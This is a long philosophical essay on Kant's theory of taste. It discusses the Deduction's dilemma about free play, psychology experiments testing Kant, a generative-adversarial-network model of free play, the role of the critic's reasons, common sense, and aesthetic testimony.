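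The problem with the second option is the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. Everyone who can walk has a pace that suits her best, but a hill that lets one person keep to her best pace can leave another out of breath. Similarly, Ruth and Daniel may each have an imagination and an understanding that work best in a certain proportion, but the tiles may produce that proportion only in Ruth.

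Most defenders of Kant accept that free play requires more than knowledge does. Allison replies that Kant wanted the Deduction to show only that people can, in general, be entitled to claim agreement for judgments of taste, not that Ruth is entitled to claim it for these tiles. Brent Kalar takes a similar position. Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell think this isn't enough, because a person always makes the claim about a particular thing. Allison seems right about what Kant intended, since Kant says that doubts about particular cases don't affect the principle. But the gap between the fourth and fifth premises is also a problem for the general claim. If a thing can suit one person's powers and not another's, it isn't clear that anyone's claim could ever be legitimate.

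Rind and Kalar think that §21 does better than §38. One advantage is that Kant can explain there why the filing cabinet isn't beautiful, since it gives the two powers a workable proportion but not the best one. That answers the first half of the dilemma but does little for the second, because Kant gives no reason to think that the same object produces the best proportion in everybody. He also doesn't show that knowledge requires people to be able to reach the best proportion, and an adequate one would be enough to recognise a cabinet.

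Karl Ameriks thinks beauty is objective in the way colour is, so Ruth can claim agreement much as she could if she called the tiles blue. If he is right, his view mostly solves the problem, but we have to give up something Kant insists on, that she judges without a concept of the object.

### Looking for help outside the Deduction

Savile and Chignell turn to §49, where Kant says that aesthetic ideas give a work of art "spirit". He defines an aesthetic idea as something imagined that prompts a great deal of thought, although no definite concept is adequate to it and no language can fully express it. His examples include Jupiter's eagle with lightning in its claws, which prompts more thoughts about majesty than a definition could contain. He also quotes a poem by Frederick the Great that compares the end of a generous life to a calm evening after a fine summer's day.

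This might supply what free play needs beyond ordinary knowledge. Everyone can think about death and generosity, so a poem that prompts many thoughts about them has a subject that readers can share. Chignell develops the proposal without appealing to morality, while Savile does appeal to it. The proposal works well for Frederick's evening but less well for the eagle, which will mean little to someone who has never heard of Jupiter. It is also hard to say what idea Ruth's tiles express. Kant claims in §51 that all beauty, in nature as well as art, expresses aesthetic ideas, but he says little to make that plausible for wallpaper.

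Other philosophers, including R. K. Elliott, Donald Crawford, Salim Kemal and Savile, think that the right to claim agreement ultimately rests on morality. Kenneth Rogerson thinks Ruth's "ought" is itself a moral demand, but on this view morality only explains why a non-moral demand is justified. They argue that everyone ought to be good and that taste, according to Kant, is closely connected with our moral nature, so we may expect taste from everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Kant doesn't use this connection in the Deduction. The connection would also justify too little. Even if everyone has a duty to develop some taste, Daniel could fulfil it by loving wild flowers, without admiring these tiles.

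Theodore Gracyk accepts the other side of the dilemma, that every object can legitimately be judged beautiful. On his view, the things we call ugly resist our efforts to unify them and so give us less pleasure than others. Ginsborg and Angela Breitenbach make the related point that if beauty isn't an objective property, no feature of the filing cabinet can rule out someone's legitimately finding it beautiful. That seems correct, and a photographer might well teach Ruth to see the cabinet that way. But Kant says some things are not beautiful, including the brook and the fire. He also says in §48 that art can make almost anything beautiful, even disease and war, but not what excites disgust. And if everything were beautiful, calling the tiles beautiful would hardly distinguish them from the wall they hang on.

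Meerbote thought the dilemma defeated Kant's claim. Guyer at first agreed, but later gave a more favourable assessment. The Deduction does show that a pleasure could come from powers everyone has without being one that everyone in fact feels, so Kant's combination of feeling and universality is not absurd. But the replies don't establish that what suits Ruth's powers will also suit Daniel's.

### Being wrong about one thing

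Kant admits in §38 that people often misapply the principle. Ruth can't measure the beauty of the tiles as she could measure a square. She can only bring them under a relation between imagination and understanding that she feels, and he says it is easy to make a mistake in doing so. But such a mistake doesn't count against the principle, any more than a mistake about a square counts against the definition of a square. In the footnote he compares it to misapplying a privilege that a law grants. A driver who wrongly believes she is on the main road may claim the right of way and cause an accident, but the law on right of way remains valid.

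As in §8, people go wrong by letting something else into the judgment. According to the footnote, this is either a sensation or a concept of the object. Ruth may like the tiles because the blue is restful, or because she has read that they are valuable. Kant thinks that if she has kept such things out of her judgment, her claim holds for everyone.

It follows, surprisingly, that two people who both judge purely could never disagree about whether a thing is beautiful. If Ruth admires the tiles and Daniel doesn't, at least one of them must not be judging purely. Kant needs the fifth premise, the one in doubt, to be sure of this. It also means that no disagreement could ever count as evidence against him, because he can always attribute it to an impure judgment. The driver's case is different, since anyone can look at the road signs.

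### Candy, teddy bears and a memory task

In 2017 Aenne Brielmann and Denis Pelli, psychologists at New York University, tried to test Kant's views on beauty in "Beauty Requires Thought", a study published in *Current Biology*. According to *Psychologists Test Kant's Aesthetics*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, 62 people said how much pleasure and beauty they felt while they looked at an image, tasted a candy or touched a soft teddy bear. Some images were beautiful, some merely nice, and some neutral, like a chair in a furniture catalogue. The more beauty people felt, the more pleasure they reported.

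Brielmann and Pelli then gave people a memory task to do at the same time. In this "2-back" task, a person follows a series of items and has to notice when one matches the item two places earlier. The distraction greatly reduced the beauty and pleasure people got from whatever they otherwise enjoyed most, but had little effect on things they enjoyed less. Brielmann and Pelli concluded that they had confirmed Kant's claim that only the pleasure of beauty requires thought, and that they had disproved his claim that pleasures of the senses can't be beautiful, because some people called the candy beautiful.

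Luoto (2017), in a commentary also called *Beauty Requires Thought*, rejected the first conclusion. In one of the experiments, 55% of participants still rated an image they had chosen themselves as definitely beautiful while doing the memory task. He added that people's judgments of how attractive a face is after seeing it for a tenth of a second agree closely with those they make with unlimited time. Infants of two or three months already look longer at attractive faces. The 55% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a memory task makes people less able to think but doesn't stop them thinking.

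Bluehm (2018), in *Commentary*, replied that Luoto and the psychologists Brielmann and Pelli were discussing different things. Quick responses to faces belong with sexual attraction and care for infants, which for Kant serve a purpose, whereas free play serves none. She also corrected Brielmann and Pelli for describing free play as holding between sensation and understanding. For Kant it holds between imagination and understanding, since sensation is only what we passively receive. She added that they had taken the claim that beauty requires thought from a 1764 essay, in which Kant still called beauty agreeable and said that it charms.

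Bluehm notes that 37% of participants on the candy trials answered "definitely yes" when asked about beauty, but that most of them said sucking candy had a personal meaning for them, such as a childhood memory. That hardly disproves Kant, who would treat a fond memory of sweets the same way as the friend's wedding that made Ruth love a poem.

The memory task result doesn't favour Kant over his rivals either. Baumgarten and Hume both gave thinking some part in the experience of beauty, so they too would expect distraction to spoil the pleasure. To test free play, a psychologist would have to separate thinking that ends in a concept from thinking that doesn't, perhaps by comparing people trying to identify a pattern with people just looking at it.

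In *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) presented 21 people with an image they had chosen as "movingly beautiful", another image or a candy for between 1 and 30 seconds. The participants rated their pleasure continuously on a touchscreen and then said whether they had felt beauty. The duration made no difference to the feeling of beauty or the strength of the pleasure. So if free play produces the pleasure, it doesn't need half a minute to do so. This is compatible with Kant, who says that the pleasure tends to keep a person looking, but not that she must look for long before she feels it.

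In *Beauty, the feeling* (2021), Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli asked 851 people in the United States, Britain and India what they felt when they looked at an image, listened to music or remembered a beautiful experience. The experiences they rated highest went with intense pleasure, a wish to continue, perceived harmony in variety and an impression of universality, among other things. These four features resemble Kant's description of beauty. The impression of universality doesn't necessarily conflict with the surveys by Cova and colleagues, since people may feel as if everyone would share their pleasure and still refuse to call someone mistaken for not sharing it. But the experiences people remembered were typically something like a family holiday, which suggests that many people weren't describing judgments of taste.

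Even a perfect experiment could show only that free play causes the pleasure, not that anyone has a right to expect it from others. Guyer responded to this difficulty in 2008 by arguing that we should give up Kant's claim to have found an a priori principle and treat his theory as a contribution to the psychology of taste. Many readers who wouldn't go that far still describe free play as an ordinary mental process that takes place in time, and they need to explain how such a process could justify a claim to everyone's agreement.

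### A model made of two networks

Another way to make free play precise is to model it. *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics* (beim Graben, 2024) compares the mind of someone looking at art with a generative adversarial network, a kind of program that has been used to produce pictures and music. Beim Graben offers the comparison as a modern reconstruction, not a literal interpretation of Kant.

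Such a program has two parts. The generator turns random noise into pictures. The discriminator receives a mixture of these and real pictures from a collection, and estimates for each one the probability that it is real. Training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart and the generator for producing pictures that the discriminator takes for real. If *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate for a real picture *x*, and *G*(*z*) is the picture that the generator makes from noise *z*, the two parts pull this sum of averages in opposite directions:

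average of log *D*(*x*) + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))

The discriminator raises the sum by giving real pictures estimates near 1 and generated ones estimates near 0. The generator lowers it by making pictures that get high estimates. For any given generator, the best possible estimate for a picture is ρ/(ρ + γ), where ρ is the picture's probability in the collection and γ its probability in the generator's output. Once the generator matches the collection, ρ and γ are equal, so the best estimate is always one half, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the training has converged.

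In beim Graben's comparison, the generator stands for imagination and the discriminator for understanding. Their contest corresponds to the free play, and convergence corresponds to the harmony that people feel as pleasure. He compares "conformity to law without a law" to a discriminator that has learned many categories but can no longer use them to decide.

The comparison is attractive because it gives imagination a productive role and makes harmony something the two parts reach together, without a result fixed in advance. But the two parts of the network have opposite goals, whereas Kant says in §9 that imagination and understanding enliven each other by agreeing. The comparison also oddly identifies harmony with the moment when the discriminator fails. Kant says in the General Remark that free play must not offend understanding, and a power that can only guess does not seem to be working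 well.

Another illustration in the same paper departs further from Kant. It is a picture of a rose that beim Graben made from hundreds of tiny images, including other roses, Kant's portrait and the novelist Umberto Eco. He describes his thoughts moving among them under the laws of association. This is close to a multicognitive interpretation. But in the General Remark, Kant says that imagination in a judgment of taste is productive and does not follow the laws of association. Someone else would also associate different images with a rose.

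That difference matters most for the question of agreement. Two networks with the same design, trained on different pictures, would settle on different outputs. Kant's fourth premise guarantees at most that Ruth and Daniel have the same design. He would also have to show that their different experiences don't affect whether the tiles please them.

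## What a critic's reasons can do

When Daniel sees nothing in something Ruth admires, she usually tells him what to look at. Professional critics do the same for strangers, and they write as if their descriptions of a work supported their verdicts on it. In a 2002 description of Joan Mitchell's painting *George Went Swimming at Barnes Hole, but It Got Too Cold*, the philosopher and critic Arthur Danto mentioned a tangle of heavy brushstrokes about a third of the way up the canvas, greys and pale blues in one corner that feel like a winter sky, and "a surprising passage of cadmium red".

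Tuna (2016), in *A Kantian Theory of Art Criticism*, uses this description to explain why Kant seems to leave no room for criticism. If nobody can infer beauty from a description, it is hard to see how the red could support a verdict. Nobody believes that surprising passages of cadmium red always give pleasure, and Danto's own pleasure can't support a verdict for others because, on Kant's view, each person has to judge for herself. According to Tuna, most Kant scholars have concluded that his theory makes everyone a critic, and therefore nobody. This would be a serious fault in the theory, since many people have learned to like a painter by reading about her.

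### What §34 leaves for the critic

In §34, Kant rejects any principle of taste but still expects critics to correct and extend people's judgments. He denies only that they can do this by stating the basis of a verdict in "a universally applicable formula". He says they should instead investigate how imagination and understanding work in these judgments, and use examples to explain how the two suit each other when a person has a particular thing in front of her.

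He then divides this task in two. As a science, criticism explains how judgments of taste are possible at all, which is what Kant does in his own book. As an art, it shows by examples where the two powers agree or clash, and it judges particular works using psychological rules about how taste actually proceeds. He gives no example of such a rule, but one might be that readers lose track of a sentence when the verb comes too late. A critic could use this rule to explain why a stanza fails, but she would still have to read the stanza to find out that it does.

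This gives critics a role but doesn't describe it in much detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's aesthetics cites a 1970 article by Donald Crawford as a reply to the objection that Kant has no place for reasons, and a similar defense of Kant by Ross Wilson from 2007. Tuna discusses Crawford's fuller account in *Kant's Aesthetic Theory* (1974), which describes two ways a critic can settle a disagreement.

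A critic's reasons can do two things. They can show that somebody's judgment is impure. If a critic points out to Ruth that she loves a poem because a friend read it at her wedding, Ruth has a reason to stop expecting everyone to agree with her, though no reason to think the poem is bad. Reasons can also show that somebody has judged on too little, for instance after hearing half of a symphony. The critic then describes the features that her own judgment rests on, so that both of them are judging the same thing.

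Tuna objects that the first task requires no expertise, since anyone can ask herself whether a wedding has affected her judgment. The second task is more promising, but Crawford himself doubted that he could say much about it. If people can only feel the form that pleases them, the critic seems to have nothing to describe.

In 2013 Rachel Zuckert gave critics a larger role. On her view, a critic notices things because she knows the medium and its history, and she sets an example of lively, informed judging that readers can follow without adopting her verdict. Tuna asks how this could work. If the critic's descriptions are evidence, they belong in a proof, and if she offers her verdict, readers can only defer to it. Kant rules out both. But this argument assumes that a description can be useful only as evidence, which isn't obvious.

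### None before few

In Shakespeare's Sonnet 73, an ageing speaker compares himself to the time of year "When yellow leaves, or none, or few, do hang" on boughs that shake in the cold. Suppose Daniel finds the poem a competent string of comparisons. Ruth thinks it is beautiful and tells him, "Look at the order. He says *none* before he says *few*."

She is right about the order, and it is odd, because most people would say "few, or none". If her remark is part of a proof, the proof would have to go something like this:

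1. Every line that lists quantities out of their usual order is beautiful.
2. This line lists quantities out of their usual order.
3. Therefore, this line is beautiful.

The first premise is false, as "Buy six eggs, or none, or two" shows, and Ruth doesn't believe it either. She might say more cautiously that an unusual order counts in a line's favour, other things being equal, but here the unusual order only makes the shopping list confusing.

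The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that reasons like Ruth's need general principles behind them, and he looked for those principles at a higher level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on aesthetic judgment, he claimed in 1958 that there are exactly three, because things are aesthetically excellent by being unified, intense or complex. He could say that Ruth's remark supports her verdict because the strange word order makes the line more intense. This view has some appeal. If Ruth praised the word order without knowing why it mattered, Daniel could reasonably ask her why, and an answer such as "it holds the poem together" sounds as if it would count in favour of other poems too.

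The usual reply is that a feature that helps one poem can harm another. In *Don Juan*, Byron's rhyme of "intellectual" with "hen-peck'd you all" is one of the best jokes in the poem, but a rhyme like that would wreck the end of Sonnet 73. The British philosopher Frank Sibley made the same point about humour. Tuna reports that he thought calling a work humorous, without saying more, is praise, but that humour becomes a fault if it weakens the force of a tragic work.

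Beardsley could answer that his principles survive this, because intensity is a merit in both poems, and Byron's rhyme makes *Don Juan* more intense but would make the sonnet less so. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that this answer involves three layers: plain features such as rhyme and word order; then unity, intensity and complexity; and finally excellence. There may be laws that connect the second layer with the third, but there are none that connect the first with the second. So Ruth can't prove to Daniel that the line is intense any more than she can prove that it is beautiful.

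Sibley argued in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) that this gap exists for all the words critics typically use, such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", but he allowed that plain facts can rule such words out. If someone hears that a painting in the next room consists only of a bar or two of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn background, she can be sure it isn't garish or flamboyant, but she can't tell whether it is delicate or just dull without looking at it.

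### The remark as a direction

In 1949 the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg rejected the assumption that a critic's description has to be a premise. In his main example, which Tuna sets out, the critic Goldscheider compares the outline of the lit figures in the foreground of El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* to a violently rising and falling wave. Isenberg remarks that anyone can produce a wavy outline with a few lines on paper, so this can't be the quality that Goldscheider wants people to admire. According to Isenberg, a critic gives us "directions for perceiving". The description narrows down the ways a person might look at the painting and guides which parts she groups together, and she finds out what the critic meant only by looking. Isenberg compares the viewer to someone who searches for a seashell because he has heard that it is valuable, and finds an oyster with a pearl.

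Isenberg also thought that a more exact description would be no better as a proof. Someone could plot El Greco's outlines on a graph and write equations from which another person could draw them to any accuracy, but that person would still have to look at the drawing to reach a verdict.

Ruth's remark makes more sense as a direction of this kind. It gives Daniel something to listen for when he returns to the line. "Yellow leaves" has him picture a tree in autumn, and "or none" makes the tree bare. He expects the list to end there, because there can't be fewer leaves than none, but "or few" restores some of them. The line may now sound to him like a man who looks again, at the tree or at himself, and finds that he has exaggerated. Ruth mentioned only the order of two words, so Daniel has to hear the correction for himself, and he can do so only if he still has "none" in mind when he gets to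 "few".

Kant can accept nearly all of this. In his terms, Ruth has shown Daniel by an example how to hold the words of the line together, and whether they then please him is up to his own feeling. Tuna is more cautious about bringing Kant and Isenberg together. She reads Isenberg, Sibley and Mary Mothersill, another American philosopher, as realists who think the critic helps people perceive an aesthetic property the work really has, whereas Kant denies that beauty is a property of things. She is right about this difference, but the idea of a direction doesn't require realism about beauty, because Ruth is pointing to the order of the words, which is there whether or not beauty is a property of the line.

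Williams argues in *Kant on Aesthetic Attention* that Kant has his own account of aesthetic attention, in which people attend to a beautiful thing's form and, at the same time, to their own state of mind. If that is right, Ruth can guide Daniel's attention to the line, but she can't notice for him how he feels while he reads it.

In *Beauty Restored* (1984), Mothersill imagines trying to get someone to admire a cactus. Showing him the cactus and crying "Behold!" isn't enough, because its colour may be pleasing and its shape grotesque, and pointing doesn't separate the two. The critic has to use a concept, such as *colour*, to tell him what to attend to. This helps explain how critics can talk so much about beauty, which people judge without a concept. The concept of colour directs his attention, but the beauty of the cactus doesn't follow from it.

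Mothersill also holds that there are no laws of taste and that nothing more fundamental explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry disagrees, saying that Hume and Kant had already explained it: verdicts that rest on pleasure are subject to different constraints from facts about shapes or sounds. This explanation gives Kant's account a limited advantage, since it leaves open whether some rule could happen to match people's verdicts.

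### Good of its kind

Some critical reasons do support a conclusion in the ordinary way. Noël Carroll argues in *On Criticism* (2009) that critics should mainly decide whether a work succeeds as the kind of thing it is. He thinks this requires no taste, just as nobody needs taste to find out whether a vacuum cleaner cleans carpets. One of his examples, which Tuna retells, is Joan Acocella's review of Mark Morris's *Mozart Dances*. Acocella treats the work as abstract modern dance, where the difficulty is to make the movement accessible to an audience. She argues that Morris succeeds because a faint story runs through the dances, and she supports this by describing moments such as the male soloist looking upwards with his fists against his chest. In the last section, some dancers hold their hands over their hearts while others stretch out their arms as if asking a question.

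Carroll's critic therefore relies on the principle that a suggested story is a merit, but the principle applies only to dances of this sort. It is much more modest than Beardsley's three, which makes it easier to believe. However, Carroll leaves out whether the audience enjoys the work, which is a difficulty for anyone interested in beauty.

Tuna tries to restore the role of enjoyment. She accepts that Carroll's reasons support judging a work good of its kind, which Kant calls a judgment of perfection. On her view, these judgments then inform people's judgments of taste by identifying what the audience is responding to, which nobody could otherwise put into words. Her account explains better than Crawford's why critics need to know something about dance or painting.

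The step from success to pleasure is still the weak point. A man in the audience could agree with Acocella's argument, accept that Morris has solved his problem, and yet be bored. If anything in the review changed his mind, it would probably be the descriptions of the fists and the outstretched arms, once he watched for them at another performance. The descriptions are evidence that the dance tells a story, but they would affect his taste by showing him where to look, as Ruth's remark does for Daniel.

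### Telling whether the remark worked

Ruth's direction succeeds only if something changes when Daniel reads the line again, whereas a proof would have succeeded as soon as he could no longer deny the conclusion without contradicting himself. Agreeing with her remark isn't enough, since he could agree immediately that "none" comes before "few" and still hear nothing new. Saying that he now likes the line isn't enough either, since, as Kant mentions in §33, a person may pretend to be pleased so that others won't think he lacks taste.

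A better test is to change the line. "When yellow leaves, or few, or none, do hang" has the same words and metre, and almost the same meaning. If Daniel notices that the leaves now simply dwindle away, Ruth has shown him something about the original. If both versions sound alike to him and he calls only Shakespeare's beautiful, his verdict must rest on something else, such as Shakespeare's reputation or a wish to please Ruth. Mothersill, following Sue Larson, argues more generally that a person who calls one thing beautiful and another not, but can't tell them apart, is inconsistent and has been influenced by something besides the things themselves.

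The same test helps identify remarks that please people in the wrong way. Suppose Ruth had made up a story that Shakespeare wrote the line on the day his last friend died. Daniel might be moved, but he would be just as moved if the words came in the other order.

It is also a good sign if Daniel notices things in the sonnet that Ruth didn't point out. Later in the poem, the speaker compares himself to the twilight after sunset, and then to a fire still glowing on its ashes. Daniel may notice that in both cases, as with the few leaves, a little is left after most has gone. Ruth never mentioned either image, so he can't be repeating what she said.

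Even so, Daniel might hear everything that Ruth hears and not enjoy it. Isenberg allowed for this when he said that the critic tries to bring about a "sameness of vision", which may or may not lead to the same feeling. Suppose that Daniel passes every test and still finds the self-correction fussy.

Mothersill would suspect that he hasn't yet grasped the line as Ruth has, because she thinks people who grasp it the same way will take the same pleasure in it. According to Tuna, Kant would also think the disagreement can be resolved, at least in theory. Alan Goldman, a more recent American philosopher, thinks it possible that neither of them has made a mistake. His example is Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony, which one critic finds powerfully poignant and another finds maudlin. The two critics may know the same things about music, listen equally well, and differ only in their taste for the ultra-Romantic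 style. If so, a critic can help only people who share her sensibility. Tuna objects that there would then be no guarantee that a critic can communicate with anyone.

Goldman's description seems true of some quarrels, though it is hard to know which ones, because another remark from Ruth might still remove Daniel's complaint. But if she has nothing left to point out and he still disagrees, Kant has only his theory to support the claim that one of them must have judged impurely.

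According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Kant's aesthetics, several recent readers, including Katalin Makkai and Janum Sethi, think that Kant's "universal communicability" involves both a claim to be valid for everyone and whether one person can actually get another to share her feeling. Criticism is an obvious way to do this. If Ruth's remark brings Daniel to enjoy the line, she has passed her pleasure on to one other person, but she hasn't shown that everyone ought to feel it.

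## Other people's verdicts and the idea of a common sense

Ruth wouldn't have shown it by winning over a thousand readers either. In §31 Kant says that the universal validity of a judgment of taste rests on the autonomy of the person who judges, not on "any collecting of the suffrages of others", or counting their votes. Autonomy here means that she decides by her own feeling rather than on anyone else's authority.

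### The young poet

In §32 Kant describes a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can talk him out of it. He may go along with them against his own judgment because he wants applause, but privately he thinks the whole public has bad taste. He gives up his earlier opinion of his own accord only later, when practice has sharpened his judgment.

Kant approves of how the poet eventually changes his mind, not of his original opinion of the poem, which was probably wrong. If the poet had dropped the poem because his friends disliked it, he would have let their judgments decide his own, which Kant calls heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy.

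Kant himself raises the objection that people rightly recommend the ancient authors as models, which seems to show that they learn taste from authority. He answers that the ancient mathematicians are still models too, and nobody concludes that reason can only imitate. He distinguishes imitating a predecessor from following him. To follow a predecessor is to draw on the same sources and learn from him only how to use them. For example, instead of imitating Horace by borrowing his metres and his remarks about wine, a poet can read the odes until he hears for himself the effect of a well-placed word, and may then write something quite unlike them.

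Kant even says that taste needs examples more than any other talent does, especially examples of what has won the longest approval as culture progressed. Without them, he says, it would sink back into crudeness. He thereby concedes a good deal to other people's verdicts. The poet can find out which works have kept their admirers only by asking what others have thought, so their verdicts determine which books he reads, though not how he judges them. If earlier readers neglected a great poet, the young poet will form his taste without that work and may never notice the loss.

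### A forest or a town

Suppose Daniel looks across a valley and sees a forest, while everyone with him sees a town. In §33 Kant says that such a person will doubt his own eyes. Others can observe for him, and if many of them have seen a town, that may be adequate proof that it is one, even though he still seems to see trees.

If a hundred people admire a poem that leaves Daniel cold, their praise "will not force his inmost agreement", Kant says. Daniel may begin to wonder whether he has read enough poems to have formed his taste, just as he wondered about his eyes. But he sees that other people's pleasure is no proof that the poem is beautiful. When others disagree with us, we may rightly re-examine our own verdict, but according to Kant their disagreement can never convince us that it is incorrect.

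Daniel has a reason for doubt in both cases, but other people's word can settle only the doubt about the town. He can accept that there is a town across the valley and set off to find a hotel there. With the poem, he can only read it again. If he still feels no pleasure in it, the hundred admirers can help him only by pointing out something in the poem, as Ruth did with the yellow leaves.

Daniel's worry about how much he has read deserves more attention than Kant gives it. Matherne (2021), in *Aesthetic Autonomy and Norms of Exposure*, argues that, on a Kantian view, people can evaluate works autonomously only if they have had enough exposure to them. This seems right, because someone who has read only three poems can insist on judging the fourth for himself but has very little to judge it with. The hundred admirers may give him a reason to read many other poems before he returns to this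 one.

### Possible judgments

According to Kant, someone who judges alone can claim to speak for everyone by appealing to a common sense. Common sense, as he uses the term, judges by feeling. It differs from the good sense of ordinary conversation, which judges by concepts, however dimly people grasp them (§20). For example, a man whose good sense stops him from lending money to a stranger in a great hurry could roughly say why. Kant argues that knowledge itself presupposes a common sense (§21), but in taste it serves as "a mere ideal norm" (§22).

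The common sense is ideal because experience, which shows only how people judge and not how they ought to, could never establish it. It is a norm because when Ruth calls a song beautiful, she offers her judgment as an example of what this shared sense would approve, and on that basis makes that judgment a rule for everyone.

In §40 Kant explains how a person can try to meet the norm. She should compare her judgment "with the possible rather than the actual judgements of others". She does this by putting herself in the place of anyone else and setting aside the limitations that happen to affect her own judgment, especially charm and emotion.

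Suppose Daniel finds a school play beautiful, but his niece has a part in it. To test his judgment, he should ask how much of his pleasure would remain for someone who had never met any of the children. The possible judgments of such strangers are a better guide here than the actual judgments of the people sitting near him. They all have children on the stage, and he would learn nothing from their unanimous praise because it has the same cause that he suspects in his own case.

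Kant then lists three maxims of ordinary human understanding: to think for oneself, to think from everyone else's standpoint, and to think consistently. He admits that they don't strictly belong in a critique of taste. The young poet thinks for himself, but he hasn't yet learned to read his poem as a stranger would. Someone who gives in to the hundred voices has stopped thinking for himself. A person can follow the first two maxims together, because considering other people's standpoints doesn't require accepting their conclusions.

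But Daniel can disregard only what he knows to be private. He knows about his niece but may not know that the set reminds him of his own school, just as the man who enjoyed the leaning barn didn't know his liking was a quirk. Other people's actual judgments would help him. If a few strangers had wandered in and been bored, he would have a reason to look for a private source of his pleasure that he had overlooked.

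Kant can accept this, but it has a consequence he doesn't want. On his theory, two people who both judge purely can't disagree about whether a thing is beautiful. So if many attentive strangers with little in common are all bored, Daniel's judgment is probably the impure one. The strangers can't replace his pleasure with boredom, but they seem to give him a reason to stop speaking for everyone. Kant might reply that they could all have missed something, as the poet believes of his public. That is true, but people who see a town could also be mistaken, and Kant still accepts their reports as adequate proof.

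Robert Hopkins described a more moderate response in 2001, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), is to suspend judgment and use the other verdicts as a prompt to investigate for oneself. This seems about right for Daniel. He doesn't have to call the play dull because the strangers did, but he shouldn't insist that it is beautiful until he has seen it again.

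### A sense people have, or one they have to acquire

At the end of §22 Kant asks whether people already have a common sense or must develop one. It may be a constitutive principle, which people must actually have for experience to be possible. Taste would then be an original and natural ability. Or it may be only regulative, meaning that reason sets people the aim of producing a common sense in themselves. In that case taste is an ability they have yet to acquire, and the "ought" in a judgment of taste means only that they could come to feel alike. Kant says that he has "neither the wish nor the power" to investigate the question yet.

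Kant's hesitation is puzzling, because one section earlier he seems to have proved that everyone has this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's aesthetics reports several responses. Guyer points out that Kant variously calls common sense a feeling, a principle and a faculty, and regards it as an unnecessary detour in the argument. Henry Allison thinks there are two common senses, one required for knowledge and one for taste, so Kant could have proved that people have the first while leaving open whether they have the second.

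Samantha Matherne accepts Allison's distinction and argues that people acquire the common sense that belongs to taste. In *Kant on Aesthetic Autonomy and Common Sense* (2019), she objects that commentators usually describe the autonomy of taste negatively, as not relying on what others say. She argues that Kant also understands it positively, as determining one's own judgment and giving oneself a law, and that people become able to do this through aesthetic education. The young poet fits this account well. He is merely stubborn at first, and becomes fully autonomous only when practice has given him his own standard by which he can find his early poem wanting.

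In *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste*, Jessica Williams argues that full autonomy requires a person to adopt common sense as a regulative principle, which is impossible without engaging with other people's judgments. If so, the young poet should keep showing his poems to his friends, even though he mustn't simply do as they say.

Others think there is only one common sense. In *Kant on Common Sense and Empirical Concepts*, Sethi takes it to be a capacity to sense the harmony of imagination and understanding through a sensation distinct from pleasure. She thinks this capacity is the basis of pleasure in beauty and that people also need it to form concepts from experience. If she is right, nobody could acquire it just by reading poems, because readers would already have needed it to form the concepts they read with.

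The view that people acquire the common sense explains §32 better, but it weakens the claim to everyone's agreement. Kant says in §38 that we may expect the pleasure from everyone because everyone already has what is needed to feel it. If people have to acquire the common sense, Ruth can ask Daniel to work towards sharing her pleasure, but she can't blame him for not feeling it yet. It is also unclear why people educated in different places would acquire the same sense.

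### On a friend's word

Ruth comes back from the cinema and tells Daniel that the film was beautiful. He has trusted her about films for years, but he hasn't seen this one. If she had told him that it lasted three hours, he could have repeated this to a colleague. But it would be odd for him to tell the colleague that the film is beautiful. He would more naturally say that Ruth thought so, or that it's supposed to be.

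Philosophers call what Ruth says pure testimony, because she gives no reasons or descriptions to support her assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on aesthetic testimony suggests that Kant, in his remarks about the hundred voices, was the first to exclude testimony as a basis for aesthetic judgment. Richard Wollheim made this a general principle in 1980, when he said that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can't pass from one person to another "except within very narrow limits". Taken strictly, the principle would even forbid judging a painting from a good photograph, so its defenders have tried to loosen it. Philosophers who think aesthetic judgments can't legitimately be based on testimony are now called pessimists, and their opponents optimists.

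Hopkins's *Beauty and Testimony* (2000) explains why Kant in particular has a problem here. Kant says that a judgment of taste claims agreement as if it were objective. But if there is something to know about the film's beauty, Hopkins asks, why can't Daniel learn it from Ruth? Kant explains why nobody can prove beauty by rules, but forgets about testimony.

One explanation is that people are bad witnesses about beauty. Aaron Meskin argues that snobbery makes them insincere about art more often than about other things, and that lack of education makes them incompetent more often. Wallbank thinks the problem is that we can't tell who is reliable. If Daniel has enjoyed every film that Ruth recommended, he knows that her taste is like his, but not that either of them has good taste. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they don't support Kant, who excludes testimony altogether. They also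 don't explain why Daniel hesitates to call the film beautiful even though he trusts Ruth completely.

In 2011 Hopkins suggested that Ruth's word may well make knowledge of the film's beauty available to Daniel, but that some further norm forbids him to use it. He didn't commit to a particular norm. One candidate is that a person has no right to a belief about a thing's beauty unless she grasps for herself what makes it beautiful. This describes Daniel's hesitation accurately, but it doesn't explain much until someone says why such a norm applies to a film's beauty and not to its length.

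"Judging the film beautiful" could mean believing that the film is beautiful, much as Daniel believes that it lasts three hours, or it could mean appreciating the film, which includes being pleased by what one sees in it. No optimist thinks that Ruth's word alone could give Daniel the appreciation, so the dispute is about the belief.

For Kant, a judgment of taste includes the pleasure. So in §33 he denies only that Daniel could make a judgment of taste about a film he hasn't seen. He leaves room for Daniel to believe something about it, as the gardener believed something about the rose in the catalogue. An example in C. Thi Nguyen's draft *The uses of aesthetic testimony* suggests what this belief might be. An art teacher praises Van Gogh's *Irises* to someone who has never seen it.

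If someone who had never seen a painting came to believe that it is very beautiful just because a teacher said so, something would seem to have gone wrong. It is easier to accept if he believes that the painting is probably beautiful, or that he is likely to find it so when he sees it. Kant can explain the difference. He denies that beauty is a property of the painting, so the teacher's praise can support only an expectation about how people will respond to it.

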